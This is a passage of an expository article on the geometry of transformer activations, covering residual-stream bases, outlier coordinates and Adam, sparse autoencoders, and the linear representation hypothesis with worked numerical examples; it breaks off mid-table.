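# The geometry of neural network activations: directions, polytopes and clusters in the residual stream

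## Background: activations, the residual stream and the tools used to study them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections. When the network processes an input, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each of its stages, or layers. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so the activations for many inputs form a cloud of points, which may be flat or bent, evenly spread or clumped. Researchers study the shapes of these clouds to learn what a network represents about its input. Most of these researchers work in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. Most of the networks they study are language models, which predict the next piece of a text.

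### From text to next-token scores

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text that a fixed procedure has split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a set vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds a vector of d numbers for each entry in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vector for each token in the text. Some models add a second vector that encodes the token's position, while others introduce position later, inside the attention computation.

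From this point on, every token position has its own running vector of d numbers, called the residual stream. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which puts d in the hundreds for small models and up to tens of thousands for large ones. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, d is 768, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024).

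The vector passes through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same size d, and the model adds that output to what is already there:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the stream after l layers. The model adds the attention output to the stream before the MLP block takes its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula repeatedly to show that the stream at any layer is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks.

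Attention moves information between positions. Each block contains several parallel heads; GPT-2 has 12 per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. For a given token, a head multiplies the stream vector by one matrix to get a query. For that position and every earlier one, it multiplies the stream vector by two other matrices to get a key and a value. The score for each position is the dot product of the query with that position's key (multiply matching entries and add up), divided by the square root of 64. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, and a last matrix maps the average back to d numbers.

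The MLP block works on each position separately:

MLP output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the d numbers to a longer list, typically four times as long. The function σ acts on each entry of that list separately, and W₂ maps the result back to d numbers. Each entry of the longer list is called a neuron. The original transformer used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, for σ, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off, and it switches where its input crosses zero. Many newer models use smoother or gated functions, such as SwiGLU in Meta's Llama 3, which have no sharp switch.

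The unembedding matrix follows the last layer and holds one vector per vocabulary entry. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, writes the score of a candidate token as the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final stream vector. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the final stream vector is a sum that includes each block's output, each score is a sum of dot products, and each block contributes a separate part of it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this decomposition term by term in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It holds exactly only if one treats the scale of the last normalisation step, explained below, as a constant.

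### Lengths, angles and changes of basis

Suppose the stream had only three dimensions, and two inputs gave the activations h = (2, 1, 2) and g = (1, 2, 2). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 3 for both. Their dot product is 2·1 + 1·2 + 2·2 = 8. Dividing this by the product of the lengths gives the cosine similarity, 8/9 or about 0.89. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The distance between h and g is the length of their difference, (1, −1, 0), which is about 1.41.

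A direction is a vector of length one, for example u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of h with u is 2, which is how far h extends along u. The part of h that lies along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 2), is orthogonal to u. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a chosen set of vectors. The multiples of u alone form a line. The vectors u and v = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) together span the plane of points whose third coordinate is zero, and the part of h that lies in that plane is (2, 1, 0).

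We can also describe h in coordinates other than the stored ones. With u, v and the old third axis as the new axes, h becomes (2, −1, 2) and g becomes (2.2, 0.4, 2). The lengths are still 3 and the dot product is still 8, because this change of basis is a rotation. Stretching an axis, however, can change lengths and angles. Doubling the third coordinate of both vectors raises their cosine similarity from 0.89 to 0.95. Statements about angles or distances therefore depend on the relative scale of the axes, and statements about single coordinates depend on the choice of axes. Whether the residual stream's stored axes are special is in doubt, because one could rotate the stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it and leave the model's output the same. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that trained models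 do have preferred axes.

Before each block, current models also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. For h the mean is 1.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, so the first two steps give (0.71, −1.41, 0.71). Ferrando and colleagues describe the subtraction as a projection onto the plane orthogonal to (1, 1, 1) and the division as a mapping onto a sphere of radius √d. The vector 2h would land on the same point as h, so the blocks receive information about the stream vector's direction but almost none about its length. Some models, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm that skips the subtraction.

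### Room for nearly orthogonal vectors

A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions, which seems like a tight limit for a transformer's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLP blocks contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the outputs of all those neurons must pass through the stream to reach later layers.

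Many more directions fit if they need only be *nearly* orthogonal. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The chance that the cosine similarity of a random pair exceeds a tolerance ε in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). A set of N vectors has about N²/2 pairs, so if N is below exp(dε²/4), the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is less than 1, and some set of N vectors must exist in which no pair does.

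With 2,304 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.2, which allows angles between about 78 and 102 degrees, this argument guarantees room for about ten billion directions. At a tolerance of 0.1, it guarantees only about 300, fewer than the 2,304 exactly orthogonal directions that fit in the space, so the bound is crude at that tolerance. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses random constructions of this kind to show that the number of features a layer can hold may grow exponentially with its width. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites a bound by Noga Alon, under which the number of nearly orthogonal vectors can grow at most exponentially with the number of dimensions.

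### The tools

Nobody can look at 2,304 dimensions, so researchers rely on a handful of methods that reduce them to something smaller.

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of activations, subtracts their mean and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation orthogonal to that one, and so on. Researchers usually visualize the shape of a representation with a scatter plot of the first two or three components. Because the plot is a projection, points far apart in the full space can overlap in it. It may also fail to show a property that the model uses, if that property accounts for very little of the variance.

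A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a review is positive, from the activation. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a learned vector and b is a learned number, so its weights define a direction. High accuracy on new examples shows that the property can be decoded from the activation, but not that later layers use it.

Computing a difference-of-means vector requires no training. The vector is the mean activation for inputs with a property minus the mean activation for inputs without it, so it points from the centre of the second group to the centre of the first.

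Both methods require labels, and thus a researcher who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The vectors a₁ to aₘ are the dictionary, b is a fixed offset, and the strengths z₁ to zₘ are zero or positive. Each dictionary vector, together with its strength, is called a latent. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which drives most strengths to zero. Designers usually fix the length of the dictionary vectors at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors to compensate. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) uses an SAE with roughly 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B,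 whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. About 82 of the latents are active on an average token.

Researchers use steering to test whether a direction causally affects a model's output. During a run, they replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector from any of the methods above and α sets the strength, and observe how the output changes. They can also remove a direction by subtracting h's component along it. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues caution that the added vector may disturb several features at once, or act through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

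### Points, feature vectors and regions

Three kinds of object share the same d-dimensional space, and papers on its geometry do not always specify which kind they describe. The small example is enough to tell them apart.

The vectors h and g are activations for particular inputs, so the shape of a cloud of these vectors depends on which texts the researcher ran through the model. For example, a list of weekdays and a page of source code will give different clouds.

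The vector u could instead be the vector assigned to a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as positive sentiment. In that case, u need not be the activation for any input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) distinguishes activations from feature vectors by writing f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the activation for input x, the columns of A are the feature vectors, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. The formula assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features correspond to directions. Garg and colleagues stress that even under this assumption, the vector that the network adds to the activation when a feature is present need not be the same as the vector that a probe uses to measure that feature.

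A ReLU neuron whose input is the first coordinate minus the second is on for h, where that input is 1, and off for g, where it is −1. The plane where the two coordinates are equal divides the space in two, and the neuron is linear on each side. Many neurons together divide the space into many regions. The weights alone determine these regions, so they exist even if no input lands in them. Although h and g point in similar directions and have nearly the same reading along u (2 and 2.2), they lie in different regions.

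A polytope is a convex shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a triangle or a cube. Researchers have used the word for three different things, each of which needs separate evidence: a shape that activations fill, a shape with feature vectors at its corners, and a region between cuts.

### Why a shape needs a null baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the photographs' emotional content, because the researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers studying neural networks use a null baseline, which means running the same analysis on a system that cannot contain the structure in question and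 checking whether the analysis still finds it.

This precaution matters because some geometric structure appears even without training. Ten random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions are nearly orthogonal to one another, so the distances between their endpoints differ by only a few per cent. The endpoints therefore form an almost regular simplex, the higher-dimensional relative of the triangle and the tetrahedron. PCA returns a leading component for any cloud of points, including noise. A linear probe in d dimensions can fit any assignment of two labels to d + 1 points in general position. Every network with ReLU neurons, trained or not, divides its space into flat-sided regions.

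The right baseline depends on the claim. For feature vectors, it may be the same number of random vectors in the same number of dimensions. For a probe, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task with random labels; the probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. For activations and regions, one can repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights, or re-randomise a single block to see whether the shape depends on what that block learned. A random rotation preserves every length and angle but scrambles the coordinates, so a result that stays the same after rotation does not depend on individual axes. For a language model, a table of how often words occur near one another is often both the most demanding comparison and the easiest to compute. If the same shape appears in that table, it reflects a regularity of the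 text that counting also picks up, and it is weak evidence for anything more elaborate inside the transformer.

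## Coordinates: whether single neurons or axes carry meaning

The simplest way to interpret an activation would be to read its entries one at a time. If the 412th entry were high for French text and low for everything else, we could detect French without a probe or a learned dictionary. Whether this can work depends on which part of the network the activation comes from. There is a mathematical reason to expect single entries to have no particular meaning in the residual stream, and a reason to expect that they might have one in the hidden layer of an MLP block. Trained models don't fully match either expectation.

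### Rotating the residual stream

Every block reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream has activation h = (2, 1), and a single ReLU neuron reads with weights (1, 1) and writes along (0, 1). The neuron's input is 2 + 1 = 3, so it adds (0, 3), and the stream becomes (2, 4).

Rotating all of these vectors by about 53 degrees turns any vector (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). The activation becomes (0.4, 2.2), the reading weights (−0.2, 1.4) and the writing vector (−0.8, 0.6). The neuron's input is still −0.2·0.4 + 1.4·2.2 = 3, and the stream ends at (−2, 4), which is (2, 4) rotated. If the unembedding vectors are rotated too, every token gets the same score as before. The two models compute the same function, but the neuron doesn't change the first coordinate in the original model and moves it from 0.4 to −2 in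 the rotated one. The same account of what the first coordinate stands for therefore cannot be true of both models, and their behaviour gives no reason to prefer either one's coordinates.

Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace the rotation. Normalisation depends on a vector's length, which only rotations and reflections preserve. Standard layer normalisation weakens the argument slightly, because its mean subtraction and learned factors depend on the stored axes. However, one can absorb the factors into the next matrix, and RMSNorm omits the mean subtraction.

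Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the rotation to a real 200-million-parameter model, after replacing its normalisation with a version that treats all axes alike. The rotation changed the loss much less than retraining with a different random seed does.

However, the argument covers only the finished function, not how training arrives at it. Infinitely many rotated models are equally good, but the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) may still make training more likely to produce some of them than others.

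### Neurons and the elementwise nonlinearity

The same trick fails inside an MLP block because the function σ acts on each entry separately. ReLU turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). If we first apply the rotation above, (2, −1) becomes (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). The hidden layer therefore has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting hypothesis that elementwise nonlinearities encourage independent features to line up with single neurons.

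Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a fairly direct test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs when every other unit is frozen at its average value. They needed about a hundredth as many neurons as coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. Those outputs are linear mixtures of the same neurons, so the result favours the axes on which the nonlinearity acts. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely, which made the neurons as compact a description as SAE latents.

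A privileged axis can still have several meanings. Researchers usually study a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly, and these often fall into unrelated groups. Black and colleagues show a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps boats. In GPT-2 Medium, they found one that responds to commas in lists, belittling adjectives such as "small" and "lame", and some prepositions. Neurons like these are called polysemantic. Features at an angle to the axes would be enough to produce them, since each neuron would then respond to several features. The better-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

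Several researchers have recently argued that the field gave up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1 to faults in its architecture. The essay reports that with ordinary improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. This estimate comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata acknowledges, depends on what counts as a single job.

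*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from a newer Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, however, and the team also found some truly polysemantic neurons.

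Part of the disagreement is about what a neuron's meaning is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both contexts it pushes the model towards the token "John". Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would look polysemantic. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

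Even if most neurons are readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9 per cent allowance to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study counted how many neurons matter and did not test Cammarata's 90 per cent. Its results suggest that reading single neurons will not by itself give a short explanation of a large model's prediction.

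### Outlier coordinates and the optimiser

If the stream's axes were arbitrary, we would expect a feature's vector to be spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its length in each. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers instead reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues found such outliers in the 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer held one at some point in a test batch.

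Kurtosis measures the effect without requiring a threshold. It is large when a few entries of a list are far more extreme than the rest. The entries of a random direction, or of a sum of many random directions, behave like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, which preserves the shape of the cloud of activations, so the excess comes from how the activations line up with the stored axes.

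They then looked for the cause by elimination. Removing the axis-dependent parts of layer normalisation left the outliers in place. They next tested whether rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were responsible by training a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the blocks. The stream's kurtosis fell to 3, but the outliers reappeared in the basis the blocks used for their computation. The outliers almost vanished when every read and write had its own rotation. All of these models trained as well as the original, which suggests that the preferred axes are a side effect of training and not something transformers require. The remaining candidate was Adam, the most common optimiser for language models.

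Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4), while Adam rescales both entries to the same size and moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0). In the old axes this is (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as plain gradient descent. Adam's path therefore depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

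*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam is sensitive to the choice of axes inside attention heads, where the scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function, but one of each pair had its query and key matrices rotated together. The pairs stayed together under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 per cent. Because these rotations act within a head and not on the residual stream, the experiment does not show that Adam's sensitivity to axes produces the outliers.

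Better evidence on that point comes from changing the optimiser. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a variant of Adam that computes its running averages in a rotated basis, and the outliers almost disappeared. *S2D* (2026) cites similar findings that kurtosis grows rapidly in models trained with Adam and stays much lower with stochastic gradient descent. Adam also seems to benefit from the usual axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), it trained worse the more broadly the researchers rotated the weights, although rotating only the output side of each matrix had no such effect.

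### Massive activations and the common offset

Some of the extreme values, known as massive activations, occur at only a few token positions, often the first in the text. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), they typically arise in early MLP blocks on tokens with little meaning, persist in the residual stream and influence attention in all later layers. Many heads direct spare attention to these positions, called attention sinks.

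Papers disagree about whether the large values are useful. *S2D* treats them as mostly an artefact of optimisation, partly because rotation removes the outliers without hurting performance. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that they are needed for rescaling. One huge entry makes normalisation shrink all the others. In (1, 1, 1, 97), for example, RMSNorm reduces each 1 to about 0.02. The rotation result does not settle the dispute, because a rotated massive activation has the same length and shrinks the other components just as much, though it is no longer confined to one coordinate. Rotation shows only that the alignment with an axis is unnecessary.

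Large shared components also distort measurements of similarity. In many models, the activations for unrelated texts all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, use a simple model of this, in which each final activation is

y = R(ρm + √(1 − ρ²) v)

Here R is the length, m is a direction common to all activations, v is a unit vector orthogonal to m that differs between contexts, and ρ sets the size of the common part. If ρ is 0.9, two activations with unrelated v have a cosine similarity of about 0.81, and two with opposite v still have 0.62. Subtracting the mean activation changes these values to about 0 and −1. Using Euclidean distance instead doesn't easily solve this, because it depends on length as well as direction. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B,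 Mudarisov and colleagues found that activations turned towards their final direction while their distance from the final state hardly changed.

Subtracting the mean removes an offset that all tokens share, but not one that only a few tokens have. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that after this subtraction, the first principal component accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced that share from 97 to 3 per cent, while in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7 per cent.

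The share of variance explained, the usual score for an SAE, is therefore nearly uninformative in the worst cases. An SAE that reconstructs the dominant component well scores close to 100 per cent however poorly it reconstructs the rest. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but only 67 per cent of the variance outside the dominant component.

The dominant component also makes the latents unreliable. Delisle and Tan mainly used SAEs that cap the number of active latents but don't penalize their strengths. Suppose such an SAE must rebuild the vector (10, 0). It can use one latent along (1, 0) with strength 10, or two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Many other combinations work equally well, and different training runs settle on different ones. Deleting the first latent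 of the pair leaves (5, −3.75). This introduces an error in the second coordinate, which was zero before, so the latent looks very important to the model. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

In this example, the pair has a total strength of 12.5 and the single latent only 10, so a penalty on the sum of the strengths favours the single latent. Adding this penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. Delisle and Tan's main fix is to remove the first principal component before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. This raised the share from 4–39.5 to 73–99.5 per cent in the affected models. Even then, only 44 to 68 per cent of all latents in the dictionary recurred, so massive activations explain only part of the instability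 of SAEs. Several published dictionaries, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, are barely affected.

### The prediction direction

Guda proposes a different kind of privileged axis, defined by its function rather than stored as a coordinate. This axis, the prediction direction, is the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict, scaled to length one, so it changes whenever the predicted token does.

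Guda splits the activations for a set of prompts into four orthogonal parts. P is the component along the prediction direction. After removing P, Guda runs PCA across the prompts and calls the leading few components D. A second PCA on what is left gives S, and the remainder, F, still spans thousands of dimensions. To measure how many dimensions each part really uses, Guda takes the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along its principal components and computes the participation ratio:

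effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2.

On questions with one-token answers, D had an effective dimension of about 4 and S about 10.5, averaged over ten instruction-tuned models whose streams range from 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions. Neither grew with the width of the stream. On open-ended prompts, D's average rose to 13.6, so it depends on how varied the prompts are. Guda concludes that models make their predictions through a narrow interface of fixed size. But the effective dimension of F, between 33 and 65, did not grow with width either. The fixed size may therefore be due as much to the prompts as to any special region near the prediction.

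The prediction direction was also nearly orthogonal to the main axes of variance, at average angles of 84 to 87 degrees. This is weak evidence that training separates the two, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically within about a degree of perpendicular to any given axis.

A comparison with ordinary PCA is more informative. Guda measured how tightly the prompts cluster in each part by dividing the distance to a near neighbour by the average distance between prompts. Clustering was strongest in D and weakest in F. A control that split the space by variance alone, ignoring the prediction, reproduced 80 per cent of this gradient on the one-token questions but only 46 per cent on a mixture of languages, code and mathematics. The control also divided the space differently, so the prediction direction does not account for the whole gap. D and S are both orthogonal to that direction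 by construction, and one ranks as "closer" to the prediction than the other because it has greater variance.

Guda's interventions show that the model depends on far more than this narrow region. Scrambling F once, at an early layer, changed the next-token probabilities 50 to 1,000 times as much as disturbing D or S. Most of that difference arises because F contains nearly all of the stream's dimensions.

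## Directions: what it means for a feature to be represented linearly

A feature does not have to line up with a stored axis to be easy to find. It may instead lie along a fixed direction that mixes many coordinates, and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features do. As a formula, it states that

h(x) ≈ b + z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

Here zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in input x, and aᵢ is a vector that is the same for every input. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, but the hypothesis is stronger because it is about how the network builds its activations, not only how well a sum can approximate them.

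### Several claims in one formula

Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream represents French text with the vector (1, 0) and formal text with (0.6, 0.8). The formula implies that features add, so a formal French text has the activation (1.6, 0.8), with no extra term for the combination. It also implies that a stronger feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction, so the formality of a text that is twice as formal contributes (1.2, 1.6).

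A third claim is that a linear probe can read each feature. The probe (1, −0.75) works for French here because its dot product is 1 with the French vector and 0 with the formal one. When there are more features than dimensions, not every feature can have an exact probe like this, so the claim needs its own evidence. Finally, researchers often assume that adding (1, 0) to an activation will make the model write in French. That depends on the later layers, which the formula does not describe.

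*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists other properties that people tend to assume along with these, such as that the same direction works in every context and that different features have orthogonal directions.

The hypothesis also has a strong and a weak form, a distinction that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) takes from Smith (2024). In the strong form, all features that a network uses are directions. Several counterexamples refute this, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. In the weak form, some features are directions. This is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can reply that any feature that fails the test was not one of the "some".

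Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers state the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. They also distinguish forming a representation from using it. A feature is linearly represented if some linear map Wh + b predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. The evidence below shows that one can hold without the other.

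### Reading directions and writing directions

The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests a common direction for gender. The pattern did not hold consistently across analogies. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75 per cent of one collection of analogies but under 30 per cent of a larger one.

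Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out what the king–queen pattern implies for a language model's last layer. Let h be the final activation and γ(y) the unembedding vector of token y. Because the score of y is h·γ(y), the log-odds of two tokens depend on the difference between their vectors:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

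If the differences for queen and king, woman and man, and other such pairs all point along one vector r, then r is a reading direction, and h·r measures how strongly the context favours female words over male ones. The algebra is exact, so the only empirical question is whether the differences are parallel.

Changing a concept requires a different vector from the reading direction. Adding w to h changes the log-odds for any pair of tokens by the dot product of w with the difference between their unembedding vectors. A writing direction for gender should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of the French "roi" over "king". It must therefore have a positive dot product with the reading direction for gender and a zero dot product with the reading direction for language.

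For example, if the reading directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for English to French, adding (1, 0) raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged, so it is the writing direction for gender. By the same reasoning, the writing direction for language is (0, 1). For both concepts, the reading and writing directions are 45 degrees apart.

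Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain the difference by how vectors behave under a change of coordinates. If we replace every activation h by Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, a writing vector w becomes Aw. We must multiply a reading vector r by the inverse transpose of A to keep its readings the same. These two rules agree when A is a rotation, but not when it is a stretch. Yao and colleagues prove that there is no general way to convert one kind of vector into the other without first choosing an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

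### The causal inner product

The training objective does not favor the ordinary dot product over other inner products, because stretching the activations and adjusting the unembedding vectors to match changes angles but no token's score. Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product so that concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable, are orthogonal. Gender and language are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because a word cannot be both French and Russian.

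To estimate the inner product, they assume that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a random word is French tells us little about its gender. This leads to

⟨r, r′⟩ = rᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ r′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. In the small example, if gender and language vary independently with variance 1, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the reading direction (1, 0) by that inverse gives (1, −1), and multiplying (1, 1) gives (0, 1). These are the two writing directions found above. The causal inner product therefore converts reading directions into writing directions, which is useful because pairs of words are much easier to collect than pairs of contexts that differ in a single concept. The assumptions do not determine it uniquely, however,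 and the formula is the simplest of a family of options.

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and translations. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference between the two words in a pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. They then took contexts where "king" fits as the next word, such as "Long live the", and added the writing direction for male to female. The odds of "queen" over "king" rose steadily, while the odds of "King" over "king" barely changed. When they added enough of the direction, "queen" became the most likely next word.

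They also reported that most pairs of separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because dividing out the covariance makes the cloud of unembedding vectors roughly spherical, and random directions in such a cloud are nearly orthogonal anyway. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, found the same orthogonality practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. The steering results don't depend on the orthogonality result.

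The method applies only to the last layer, where the model multiplies activations directly by the unembedding vectors. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that it also requires binary concepts and pairs of single-token words. Truthfulness has no such pairs, and the words in a given pair may differ in more than one concept.

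### How many features a linear probe can read

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, where an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover each weight. The difference affects how many features fit into d dimensions.

Suppose each feature vector has length 1 and serves as its own probe. The reading for feature i is then

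aᵢ·h = zᵢ + the sum of zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ) over the other active features j

The second term is interference. If at most k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, we can keep the total error below ε by making every cosine similarity smaller than ε/k. The earlier bound for random vectors then guarantees that m features fit in about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions. A million features, with ten active at a time and an error of at most 0.5, would need about 22,000 dimensions. With twenty active, they would need four times as many.

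The required width thus depends mainly on k, the number of features active together, while the total number of features can still grow exponentially with width. Garg and colleagues prove that no other choice of vectors and linear probes can do much better, since the width must grow almost with the square of k. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features that could have produced the activation needs a width only proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. A layer could therefore hold features as a linear sum that no linear probe can read accurately. Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe, as in a neuron, does not help much.

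These guarantees cover the worst case, and a real model may not need them. For random vectors, the interfering terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so the typical error is about √(k/d) when all strengths are near 1. With the 82 active latents and 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma 2 SAE mentioned earlier, the typical error is about 0.19. Guaranteeing an error below 0.5 for every combination of 82 out of 16,000 features would require about a million dimensions by the formula above. A model that tolerates occasional errors can therefore represent far more features than the guarantee allows.

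The same theory shows how far apart reading and writing can be. Take two features in four dimensions, with these vectors:

| Feature | Writing vector | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|
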